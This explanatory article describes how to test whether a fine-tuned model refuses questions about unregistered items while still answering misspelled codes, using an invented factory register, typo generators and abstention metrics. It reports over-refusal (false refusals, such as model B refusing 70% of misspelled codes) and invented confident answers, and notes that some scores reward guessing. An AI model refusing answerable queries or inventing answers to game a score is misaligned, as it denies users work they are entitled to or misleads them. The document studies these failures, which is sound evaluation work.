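# Testing whether fine-tuned language models refuse unknown items and still understand typos

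## Why should a model refuse an unknown item but answer a misspelled one?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies use it to make a general model do a particular job, such as answering questions about a parts register, a drug list or a product catalogue. Such a model covers a fixed set of items, but some users ask about an item outside the set, and others mistype the name of an item in it. The model should refuse in the first case and answer normally in the second. Neither name matches anything in the fine-tuning examples, so a model that treats all unmatched names alike will get one of the two cases wrong.

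Suppose a factory fine-tunes a model on the following invented register, so that technicians can ask how often to service a machine.

| Code | Equipment | Service interval |
|---|---|---|
| PUMP-417 | Coolant pump | 90 days |
| PUMP-902 | Drainage pump | 60 days |
| VALVE-208 | Steam relief valve | 30 days |
| MOTOR-655 | Conveyor motor | 180 days |

Suppose a technician asks a model for the service intervals of PUMP-417, PMUP-417 and CRANE-530. The factory's register lists 90 days for PUMP-417. The model should also answer 90 days for PMUP-417, because it differs from PUMP-417 only by two swapped letters and no other entry is as close. A careful reply would add that the model took the code to mean PUMP-417. CRANE-530 doesn't resemble any entry. The factory may own such a crane, but the register has no interval for it, so the model should say that the code is not in the register.

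Some mistakes do more harm than others. If the model refuses to answer about PMUP-417, the technician probably rereads the code, corrects it and asks again, which takes half a minute. A less patient technician concludes that nobody registered the pump and leaves it alone, which is worse. If the model invents a 120-day service interval for CRANE-530, the technician can't tell from the answer that it is made up, and the crane goes onto a schedule that no engineer chose. Giving a wrong interval for PUMP-417 does similar harm, as does mistaking PMUP-417 for PUMP-902 and answering 60 days.

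A *known item*, such as PUMP-417, is one that the model's training covered or that its users can fairly expect it to know, so a question about it has a correct answer. An *unknown item*, such as CRANE-530, is any other item. *Recovery* means working out which known item a misspelled query refers to and answering about it. *Abstention* means giving no definite answer, as in "I don't know" or "that code is not in the list". Abstaining on PUMP-417, or on its misspelling PMUP-417, is a *false refusal*. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, call this over-abstention and measure it as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. A *confident error* is a wrong answer without a caveat. Any definite answer about CRANE-530 counts as one, however plausible.

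The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum, which includes replies that admit ignorance and then offer a guess. Recovery and confident error can also be hard to tell apart. PUMP-471 may be PUMP-417 with two digits swapped, or it may be another pump that nobody entered in the register. In the latter case it is a *near-miss item*, an unknown item whose name closely resembles a known one, and "90 days" is a confident error that looks just like a successful recovery. The string alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so whoever writes a test has to decide beforehand which one applies.

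### Refusals on other grounds

Language models decline requests for several reasons, and most research on the subject concerns unsafe requests, as Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *The Art of Saying No*. If a technician asks about CRANE-530, an unknown item, the question is harmless and on topic, but the model has no answer. If the technician asks how to jam VALVE-208 so that the boiler bursts, VALVE-208 is a known item, but the model should refuse because the request is unsafe. If the technician asks for a birthday poem, the model could very likely write one, but the factory may have instructed it to discuss only equipment.

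Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide refusals into two groups. The "cannot" group includes refusals due to gaps in the training data, and the "should not" group includes those due to privacy, legality, or developer instructions that forbid a task. They gave up on making the categories exclusive because a single request can fall under several. For example, a text-only model asked for an obscene picture both cannot and should not comply.

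Wen and colleagues put the decision into a formula. Given a query x and a candidate reply y, the system abstains if

a(x) < θ_a, or c(x, y) < θ_c, or h < θ_h,

where a scores whether anyone could answer the query as it stands, c is the model's confidence in its reply, h scores how well the query or the reply accords with human values, and each θ is a threshold that the designer picks. One low score is enough. "How often does the pump need servicing?" fails on a, since the register has two pumps. CRANE-530 ought to fail on c, and the request to burst the boiler fails on h. PMUP-417 should pass all three, and a false refusal occurs when the odd spelling drags a or c below its threshold although the answer is within reach.

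Off-topic requests fit this scheme least well, because the deployer decides what counts as off-topic. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses "scoping" to mean restricting a model to queries that suit its purpose. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses "operational safety" for a model's ability to accept such queries and refuse the rest. Lei, Gumma and colleagues gave each model a narrow role, then asked it factual exam questions unrelated to that role. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of these plainly off-topic questions and Llama-3.1 (8B) only 25%, while both accepted about 99% of the questions that did fit. The exam questions had correct answers, many of which the models presumably knew, so a high score suggests that a model follows its instructions but is little evidence that it would notice that CRANE-530 is missing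 from the register.

The wording of a refusal can partly show the grounds for it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, lack of capacity, the provider's rules, or ethics. Two human coders agreed perfectly on these reasons in a sample of 100 replies, so the categories are usable. But a bare refusal gives no reason, and a claim of incapacity may only be a polite excuse. It is therefore safer to determine the ground for refusal from the question than from the reply.

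A model's different grounds for refusing are related internally. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the element that calls for abstention, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activations between the two questions in each pair, then added this difference, called a direction, to the activations while the model processed new questions. This made the model abstain more often, and a direction derived from one cause (ambiguity, missing knowledge or conflict with human values) also shifted abstention for the others. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that the overlap is asymmetric. Across six models, a simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from internal activations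 also identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Training on one kind of refusal may well affect another, but testing a model on harmful requests can't replace testing it on CRANE-530.

### Changed form and changed meaning

Machine learning has older terms for two ways that inputs can differ from the training data. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and right answers alone, so the inputs look different but the same answers remain right. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the input is about, typically the arrival of a class that the training data did not contain. PMUP-417 is a small case of covariate shift and CRANE-530 of semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the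 Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic shift with a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and has no correct label to give when it receives a picture of an airplane.

Formal definitions of semantic shift differ slightly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in the relation between inputs X and labels Y while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) defines it as a change in the classes and the inputs together. The second definition suits the factory better because a new machine brings a new code.

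Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, applied the distinction to text. They assume that a representation of the input splits into semantic features, which bear on the answer, and background features, which do not, and that the two are independent. When a sentiment classifier moves from film reviews to book reviews, the background changes, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" keeps its meaning. When a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, the change is semantic. Background changes often did little harm in their experiments. For example, a classifier with 93.8% accuracy on one set of film reviews reached 92.0% on another set with reviews of different length. They suggest that for such changes, adapting the model may be more useful than detecting the unfamiliar input.

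The split is less clear for equipment codes than for reviews. In a review, the words that express the opinion are mostly different from those that identify the topic. In PUMP-417, every character helps identify the machine, so a changed character could be a typo or could refer to something else. The assumption of independence therefore fails for near-miss items, whose codes differ only slightly from known ones.

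Researchers often call both kinds of input *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. The term alone is nearly useless for the factory's model, which should answer PMUP-417 and refuse CRANE-530, although both are unlike the fine-tuning examples. Arora, Huang and He found little consensus on a formal definition. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers mean semantic shift, while some also want to identify and reject covariate shift because it tends to lower accuracy. For instance, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a photograph of a skin lesion as OOD if someone has drawn on the skin in ink, although the diagnosis is unchanged. In *OffTopicEval*, OOD stands for "out-of-domain", which depends on the deployer's policy. *Position* (2026), a paper on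 how models represent uncertainty, includes attempts to stop treating OOD as a single phenomenon in its list of recent work. A claim that a model "handles OOD inputs well" could therefore mean that it reads typos or that it rejects them.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed testing whether image recognition models tolerate changes in form but flag changes in meaning. Earlier benchmarks had either left out images with changed form (covariate-shifted images) or counted them as OOD. Yang and colleagues argued that this contradicts the main purpose of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which is still a picture of a dog.

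One of the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues built starts from a model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The model is then tested on more digits from the same collection, digits from two other collections, pictures of letters and clothing in a similar style, and finally textures, objects and scenes. It should identify every digit and flag everything else. A medical version trains the model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. The model should still diagnose chest X-rays from other hospitals but flag X-rays of bones. The factory's queries fall into the same four groups, in the same order: PUMP-417 as written in the register, the misspelling PMUP-417, a near-miss such as PUMP-471, and CRANE-530. The image detectors available at the time did poorly on this test, in part because many of them flag images that differ only in form.

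Averly and Chao object that the rule ignores the model. They argue that a system should accept a shifted input from a known class only if its model will classify it correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls this policy *failure detection*, and calls the policy of accepting every shifted input from a known class *new-class detection*. The objection is sound for a system in use. If a technician types "PM-4" and the model cannot work out the code, it should say so rather than pick a pump. But if a test used the model-specific rule as its answer key, a model that could read no misspellings and refused them all would get a perfect score on misspelled queries. A test of both abilities therefore needs the full-spectrum key, on which PMUP-417 has the same right answer for every model. Averly and Chao's argument is still a reason to treat a false refusal on a misspelled code as a smaller fault than a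 confident error.

### The stages of training

The phrase "unlike the training data" is also vague about which data. Current language models are trained in several stages, and a code unlike the data from one stage may resemble the data from another.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. It picks up most of its general knowledge from this text, which includes a great deal of misspelled writing. According to Wen and colleagues, developers rarely train models deliberately to abstain from answering at this stage.

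*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training a model on pairs of prompts and answers, written by people or other models, so that it learns to reproduce the answers. The factory would pair a question about PUMP-417 with the answer "90 days", for example. It can also pair questions about nonexistent codes with the answer that they are not in the list, and questions containing misspelled codes with the correct interval.

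In *preference training*, each example has one prompt and two replies, one marked as better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, without first training a separate model to score replies. The factory could mark "not in the list" as better than "120 days" for the unknown item CRANE-530, and "90 days" as better than "not in the list" for the misspelled PMUP-417.

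*Reinforcement training* has the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With checkable rewards, a program scores each reply by comparing it with a known answer or running a test on it. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), draws several replies to the same prompt and rates each against the rest of the group. If three of eight replies about PMUP-417 contain "90 days", those three score higher and become more likely. The register has no answer to check replies about CRANE-530 against, so the factory has to write into the answer key that the correct reply is to abstain.

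## How is a test set built that tells the two apart?

Users can ask about a known or an unknown item and spell its name correctly or incorrectly. A test of both abilities needs all four kinds of query. The right replies for the factory's register are as follows.

| | Clean name | Misspelled name |
|---|---|---|
| Known item | PUMP-417: "90 days" | PMUP-417: "90 days", ideally adding that the model took the code to mean PUMP-417 |
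| Unknown item | CRANE-530: "not in the register" | CRNAE-530: "not in the register" |

The test needs a misspelled unknown item, such as CRNAE-530, even though CRANE-530 already tests refusal and PMUP-417 already tests typos. Without it, every misspelled query has an answer, so a model can pass by answering whenever the spelling is odd. Such a model would refuse CRANE-530, which looks like a proper code, but would take CRNAE-530 for a typo of a machine in the register and give that machine's interval. The next table compares this policy with three others.

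| Policy | PUMP-417 | PMUP-417 | CRANE-530 | CRNAE-530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer for the closest entry | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Answer only if the code matches exactly | right | wrong | right | right |
| Refuse well-formed codes that are not in the register, but "correct" malformed ones to the closest entry | right | right | right | wrong |
| Answer only if the code is close enough to an entry | right | right | right | right |

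Only CRNAE-530 separates the last two policies. But a good score on misspelled unknown items is weak evidence by itself, because a model that answers only exact matches correctly refuses them even if it can't understand typos.

The factory should ask about each item twice, once with a clean name and once with a typo, and keep the rest of the question the same. If the reply changes, the typo is the likely cause. The factory should also use the same kinds of typo for known and unknown items, so that the typo doesn't reveal which reply is right.

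### The out-of-scope queries of CLINC150

Tests with unanswerable queries are older than today's chatbots. Earlier chatbots sorted each query into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as transferring money or telling a joke, and anything outside the list was *out of scope*. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries for 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 1,000 of them for testing.

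Paid online workers wrote the queries. Some of the out-of-scope queries were accidents: a worker meant to write for one of the 150 intents, but the result matched none of them. For the rest, the team gave workers prompts on topics from Wikipedia, Quora and elsewhere, and took at most four queries from each prompt. Only about 69% of these queries turned out to be out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them by hand. Without that check, the others would have been mislabelled, and models would have been marked wrong for answering them correctly.

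The same method produced both groups of queries, so they are similar in style. For example, "How are my sports teams doing" is out of scope, but its tone and length don't show that. This similarity made the test hard. BERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on the data, identified the intent of 96.9% of the in-scope queries but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones.

CLINC150 is a good template for the clean half of the factory's test, but its unknowns are kinds of request rather than items, and it has no separate set of misspelled queries.

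### Where unknown items come from

The factory could remove some real entries from the register before fine-tuning and ask about them afterwards, so that the unknown items' codes look just like those of known items. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this with chatbot datasets that had no out-of-scope queries. They picked intents at random, covering about 25% of the training examples, and treated them as out of scope.

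*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) tests chatbots that look up answers in a knowledge base. For each question, it deletes the entry that holds the answer, asks the question, then restores the entry. It first filters out entries that resemble one another in keywords or meaning, since a near-duplicate could still supply the answer. The factory can't remove an entry from a fine-tuned model before each question, so it would have to withhold a batch of entries before training. It would then be testing a model that lacks entries its technicians need, and deploying a slightly different one trained on the full register.

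Invented names avoid this problem. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up answers, creates some of its names by mixing parts of real ones and checks them against a reference database. The factory could likewise combine its own prefixes with unused numbers. It should check the results against old registers too, because a scrapped pump's number may still appear in the model's training documents.

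Near-miss items such as PUMP-471 are the hardest. If the only unknown items in a test are ones like CRANE-530, a model can pass by correcting every code that looks roughly familiar, and the test won't show how loosely it matches codes.

Off-topic requests, such as one for a birthday poem, are at the other extreme. Qian and colleagues distinguish out-of-scope queries in the chatbot's own domain, which overlap in meaning with supported queries, from those on unrelated topics, which are easier to detect. The factory should therefore report a separate score for each source of unknown items.

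### Unknown to whom?

When a model has been fine-tuned on a table, an "unknown" item can be defined exactly as one that isn't in the table. It is much harder to determine what is unknown to a base model, which hasn't yet had this fine-tuning. Its developers may not know whether a given fact appeared in the pretraining text, let alone whether the model retained it. Researchers therefore often use invented names, since no text could have taught the model anything about them.

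The two meanings can conflict. In a sample test from Foo and colleagues, the question is which Apollo mission lasted longest, and the entry with the answer is missing from the knowledge base. The model correctly replied that it was Apollo 17, which it had evidently learned in pretraining. Foo and colleagues still count such a reply as a failure to abstain, because their chatbots are for uses such as government policy, where answers should come from the approved documents. They record separately whether the answer was true. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own drug list would also have to decide whether to count a correct answer about a common drug as a failure when the drug is not on the list.

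Equipment codes mostly avoid this conflict, since no public text gives the service interval of the factory's PUMP-417. But they complicate comparisons of the model before and after fine-tuning. The base model has no data on either PUMP-417 or CRANE-530, so "I don't know" is the right reply to both. Counting its abstention on PUMP-417 as a false refusal would make fine-tuning appear to reduce excessive caution, when it only supplied the data. A fairer comparison puts the register in the base model's prompt or uses items that both versions have learned.

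### Making the typos

Most typo generators use four operations. For PUMP-417, they could give

- PUMP-427 (substitution),
- PUMPP-417 (insertion),
- PUM-417 (deletion), and
- PMUP-417 (transposition, a swap of two neighbouring characters).

The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of such operations that turns one into the other. The classic version, Levenshtein distance, leaves out transpositions, so PMUP-417 is two edits from PUMP-417. Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts the swap as one edit. CRANE-530, by contrast, is seven edits from the nearest entry, VALVE-208. Damerau reported in 1964 that more than 80% of the spelling errors in an information-retrieval system came from just one of these four slips, so one edit per name is a sensible default. *Fifty years of spellchecking* (Mitton, 2010) includes edit distance among the main steps in the development of spellcheckers.

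People's typing errors follow patterns, but the easiest typo generators to build pick characters at random. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator based on the keyboard layout. It replaces a character only with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two characters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It places typos more often in longer words and towards the end of a word. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a generator that made the same kinds of edits but ignored the keyboard.

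Zhao and colleagues found that language models coped better with MulTypo's typos than with the random ones, possibly because the models had seen similar errors in pretraining. A result for "typos" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the typos were generated.

Lists of real misspellings are another option. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, used misspellings such as "flite" for 15% of the words in their test queries. They took these from a public collection because they thought misspelling words on purpose was an unnatural task to give people. Such lists cover errors that keyboard rules miss, since people who don't know how to spell a word tend to end up further from the correct spelling than people who mistype it. But no public list contains misspellings of PUMP-417. For codes, the factory needs keyboard rules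 or its own search logs, and it should also swap characters that look alike. The United Nations' codes for ports and other transport locations leave out the digits 0 and 1 because people confuse them with the letters O and I.

### Misspelling the name or the words around it

"How ofetn should we service PUMP-417?" and "How often should we service PMUP-417?" each contain one typo. The model could ignore the misspelled "often" and still answer, but with the misspelled code it has to work out which machine the technician means. A test of whether the model recovers from typos therefore needs typos in the machine's name, and many typo generators rarely or never put them there.

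MulTypo is designed to skip any word that contains a number, so that a typo can't change the right answer to a sum. This suits arithmetic questions, but it means MulTypo would never alter PUMP-417. It wouldn't produce PMUP-417 anyway, because U and M are typed with the same hand. Sengupta and colleagues told the people who wrote their abbreviations and synonyms to leave names and similar details unchanged. Other generators choose words at random. If each of six words has a 20% chance of a typo, four-fifths of the questions will have an intact code, and about a quarter will contain no typo at all.

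Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, measured how much the position of a typo matters in a search system that looks for passages answering a question. The answer was in one of the top five passages 67.3% of the time with clean questions, 49.5% with typos in random words, and 38.9% when typos fell only on phrases that the question shared with the right passage, usually names. Although they tested a search system rather than a chatbot, the lesson for test design carries over. The factory should misspell names in one set of questions and surrounding words in another, and never average the two scores.

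The share of misspelled words also varies between tests. Zhao and colleagues used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, though 70% is more of a stress test than a reflection of ordinary typing. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) used 10% and 25% to keep questions understandable, and made five versions of each so that the result would depend less on any single typo. For a short code, the number of edits is a better measure than the share of words.

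### When a typo leads to another item

Some typos produce a valid name for something else. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic model, describes a test of an earlier version in which changing one letter turned a question about the physical benefits of fasting into one about "the hunter". The earlier model answered about the benefits of hunting. It could have recognized the typo from context, because few people ask about the physical benefits of a hunter. Codes often come without such context, and the risk of mistaking one for another depends on how many of the possible codes are in use.

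Suppose a table has 200 random codes of three letters each. There are 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible codes. A typist can change any of the three letters into any of 25 others, so each code has 3 × 25 = 75 one-letter substitutions. Take one code in the table. Each of the other 199 has a chance of 75 in 17,575 of being one of its substitutions. The chance that none of them is comes to

(1 − 75/17,575)^199 ≈ 0.43,

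which leaves a chance of about 57% that at least one substitution is another valid code. (The formula treats the 199 codes as independent. Allowing for the fact that no two are the same gives 57.5%.)

A random substitution turns one valid code into another about 1.1% of the time, not 57%, because only 199 of the 17,575 other strings are valid. In a test with one substitution for each of the 200 codes, that would happen about twice.

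Ambiguous typos are far more common. If the table contains KLD and KLT, the string KLF is not valid, but it is one letter away from both. Changing one letter of a mistyped three-letter string can produce 75 other strings. One of them is the code the typist meant, and the chance that at least one of the other 74 is also in the table is again about 57%, so more than half of these typos are ambiguous from the string alone. Typists hit neighbouring keys by mistake more often than distant ones, which helps a little if the model takes the keyboard into account. Missing letters cause about as much ambiguity as wrong ones, but extra letters cause very little. Removing one letter from a four-letter string gives at most four codes, so the chance that a second one is valid is only about 3%.

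Unknown items can also look like typos. The table is so crowded that a random code outside it has a more than 57% chance of being one letter away from a code in it, so most unknown items will be near-misses even if the test's author didn't intend it.

Using fewer or longer codes makes it less likely that a code is one letter away from another valid code. The chance falls from 57% to 19% with 50 codes instead of 200, and to 4% with 200 four-letter codes. *A note on undetected typing errors* recommends small, topic-specific word lists for spellcheckers, which reduce undetected errors for the same reason. Real registers can have more of these near matches than random ones because factories often number machines consecutively, so codes such as PUMP-417 and PUMP-418 differ by one digit.

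### Labelling ambiguous names

A test writer should compare each typo with every code in the table, not just the one it came from. A general spellchecker can't replace this comparison because it may flag correct technical terms as errors. Suppose the table contains only BQR, KLD and KLT.

| Typed code | Codes within one edit | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| BQX | BQR | Answer for BQR, saying so |
| KLF | KLD and KLT | Ask which of the two the user means |
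| KLT | KLT itself, and KLD | Answer for KLT |
| ZZM | none | Decline |

If the generator misspells KLD as KLT, which is also a valid code, the correct answer is the interval for KLT. The model receives only the string, so an answer key that lists the interval for KLD would penalise a correct reply. Such a string should be removed from the set of misspelled items. Misspelled unknown items need the same check, because a typo can turn one of them into a valid code.

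It is better to keep ambiguous strings like KLF as a separate set, and accept a clarifying question as the right reply, than to drop them. Dropping them is simple and makes every remaining label defensible, but in the table of 200 codes it would remove more than half of the one-letter substitutions. The remaining typos would be easier than those real users make, and a high score on them would not show what the model does when two codes fit equally well.

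*Jais 3* describes a set of this kind, with 10,000 prompts containing misspellings that have several plausible corrections. In one, a user asks to compare startups in Riyadh with those in "Duba", which could be a misspelling of Dubai or the Saudi city of Duba. Other prompts involve similar names, version numbers and codes. Each record lists the intended correction, the alternative readings and whether an assistant should ask for clarification. The developers meant the prompts for training but left them out because the final model no longer had the weakness. A test could use the same labels.

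If any question counted as right, a model could pass by always asking one. Den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter standard in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*. Their system answers if only one intent is plausible, lists the candidates in a question if a few are, and otherwise asks the user to rephrase. They measure how often the candidates include the true intent and how many the question offers, and they advise against offering more than seven. By this standard, "Do you mean KLD or KLT?" is a good reply to KLF, while "Could you check the code?" is little better than a refusal.

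BQX, like PUMP-471, could be either a typo or a near-miss item. The test must not contain BQX twice with opposite labels, because no model could get both right. The author can add context that shows which one it is, such as "the new machine BQX, which arrived today", or set one rule for all such strings. On a drug list, where a wrong guess could injure someone, the safest rule is to treat BQX as not on the list and allow the model to ask whether the user meant BQR.

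### Leakage between training and test

If the factory trains the model to handle typos and unknown items, the test needs typos and unknown items that weren't in the training data. If the model was trained to refuse CRANE-530 by name, refusing it again in the test shows only that the model can memorise a refusal. Even new items aren't enough if they share a pattern with the training examples.

If the training data always swaps the second and third letters, a model may learn only to undo that swap and still do perfectly on a test made by the same script. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used one program to make typos for both training and testing, so some of the improvement they found may come from learning that program's patterns. Sengupta and colleagues give better evidence that a model has learned to read typos in general, because they trained on artificial misspellings based partly on the keyboard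 and tested on the human ones from the public collection. On a set of flight queries, this training raised the score for picking out names and other details from 86.5 to 94.6 out of 100, nearly as high as on clean text.

The wording of a question can also reveal whether the item is known. Suppose an employee writes all the training questions about known items, mostly as "How often should we service X?", and a script writes those about unknown items as "What is the service interval for X?". The model can then learn to refuse the script's wording regardless of the code. If the test uses the same script, the model will appear to distinguish perfectly between items that are in the register and items that aren't. To prevent this, the factory should use each wording for all four kinds of query and keep some wordings only for the test.

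A model can also recognize unknown items by their form. If every unknown code in training starts with CRANE, the model may learn to refuse any code with that prefix. Qian and colleagues warn that chatbots trained on a given set of out-of-scope examples can overfit to them and miss others. The test should therefore include prefixes that never appeared in the refusal examples, as well as unknown codes with familiar prefixes such as PUMP.

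Larson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by splitting their data by origin. Because a worker's queries tend to resemble one another, they put all in-scope queries from one worker into the same part of the data (training, validation or testing). They split the out-of-scope queries by prompt for the same reason. The factory can likewise keep each typo method, question wording and family of codes within one part. Searching for copied text is not enough. For one of its training sets, the *Jais 3* team removed prompts that shared eight consecutive words with evaluation data. This method catches copied questions but not a shared way of making typos.

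An easy way to check whether the wording reveals which questions call for a refusal is to replace the code in every question with the same blank and train a simple classifier to identify them. The classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the language model could be relying on the same wording.

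## How are replies scored, and what does overall accuracy hide?

Once the answer key is fixed, every reply falls into one of five groups. For a known item, the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain; for an unknown item, it can only answer wrongly or abstain. Wen and colleagues set out these outcomes in a table like the one below, where N₁ to N₅ are the number of replies in each group.

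| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known item, clean or misspelled | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ (false refusals) |
| Unknown item | impossible | N₄ | N₅ |

The usual scores are ratios of these numbers, with N as the total.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (N₁ + N₅) / N |
| Error rate | (N₂ + N₄) / N |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) |
| False-refusal rate | N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) |
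| Abstention recall | N₅ / (N₄ + N₅) |
| Abstention precision | N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) |
| Abstention F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |

Recall is the share of unknown items that the model refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were justified. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

### Two models that both score 87%

Suppose the factory tests two models on 80 clean known codes, 10 misspelled known codes and 10 unknown codes.

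| Right replies | Clean (80) | Misspelled (10) | Unknown (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 9 | 0 | 87 |
| Model B | 76 | 3 | 8 | 87 |

Suppose also that model A never abstains or adds a caveat, while all of model B's failures on known codes are refusals. Model A then makes 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 confident errors. Model B makes 2 confident errors, both about unknown codes, and 4 + 7 = 11 false refusals. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of failure equally, so it can't show this difference, but most of the other scores do.

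| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 87% |
| Error rate | 13% | 2% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 87% | 98% |
| False-refusal rate | 0% | 12% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 80% |
| Abstention precision | undefined, as it never abstains | 42% |
| Abstention F1 | 0% | 55% |

The factory would probably prefer model B, since invented intervals do more harm than refusals. Model B is still poor at reading typos. It falsely refuses 5% of clean codes and 70% of misspelled ones, but its overall false-refusal rate is only 12% because there are eight times as many clean codes. The factory should therefore calculate the rate separately for each group.

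Published recall figures may not be comparable, because the formula varies. Wen and colleagues also include N₂ in the denominator, so a wrong answer about a known item counts as a missed abstention. Model B has no such answers, so its recall is the same under both formulas. If its 11 failures on known codes had been wrong answers instead of refusals, its recall would be 38% (8/21) by their formula and still 80% by the one above. The formula above is better for a test of unknown items, because the model's mistakes about known items don't affect it.

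The tie at 87% also depends on the mix of queries. In the next table, each model's success rate within each group stays the same, and only the group sizes change.

| Clean / misspelled / unknown | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's errors per 100 | B's errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 91.5% | 84.5% | 8.5 | 1 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 87% | 87% | 13 | 2 |
| 80 / 5 / 15 | 82.5% | 89.5% | 17.5 | 3 |

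Moving five queries in a hundred from one group to another is enough to give either model a seven-point lead, so whoever chooses the mix can determine which model scores higher, perhaps without noticing. Abstention precision is just as sensitive to the mix. If only one query in a hundred were about an unknown code, and the rest kept their ratio of eight clean codes to one misspelled, model B's precision would fall from 42% to about 6%, because almost all of its refusals would be of codes it should know. Recall and each group's false-refusal rate don't depend on the mix. The factory can measure those on a test with plenty of unknown codes, then use its search logs to estimate how often each kind of query occurs and weight the results accordingly.

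### The same problem on a public benchmark

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses SimpleQA to compare two of the company's 2025 models.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
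|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k and o4-mini scores 24 − 75k. The ranking reverses when 49k > 2, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads if the penalty is above about 0.04 points per error. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact threshold could be anywhere between 0.02 and about 0.06.

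SimpleQA has no counterpart to CRANE-530, because every question in it has an answer. It tests whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, and an abstention isn't necessarily a false refusal.

Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy among attempted answers. Despite the similar name, it isn't the abstention F1 defined above. It puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, at about 30% against 24%, but it too can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess always raises the expected F-score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a weak model, the bar is even lower. With c right answers, m attempts and N questions, the F-score is

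F = 2c / (m + N).

An extra attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the expected numerator of the F-score (F) and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p > F/2. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right.

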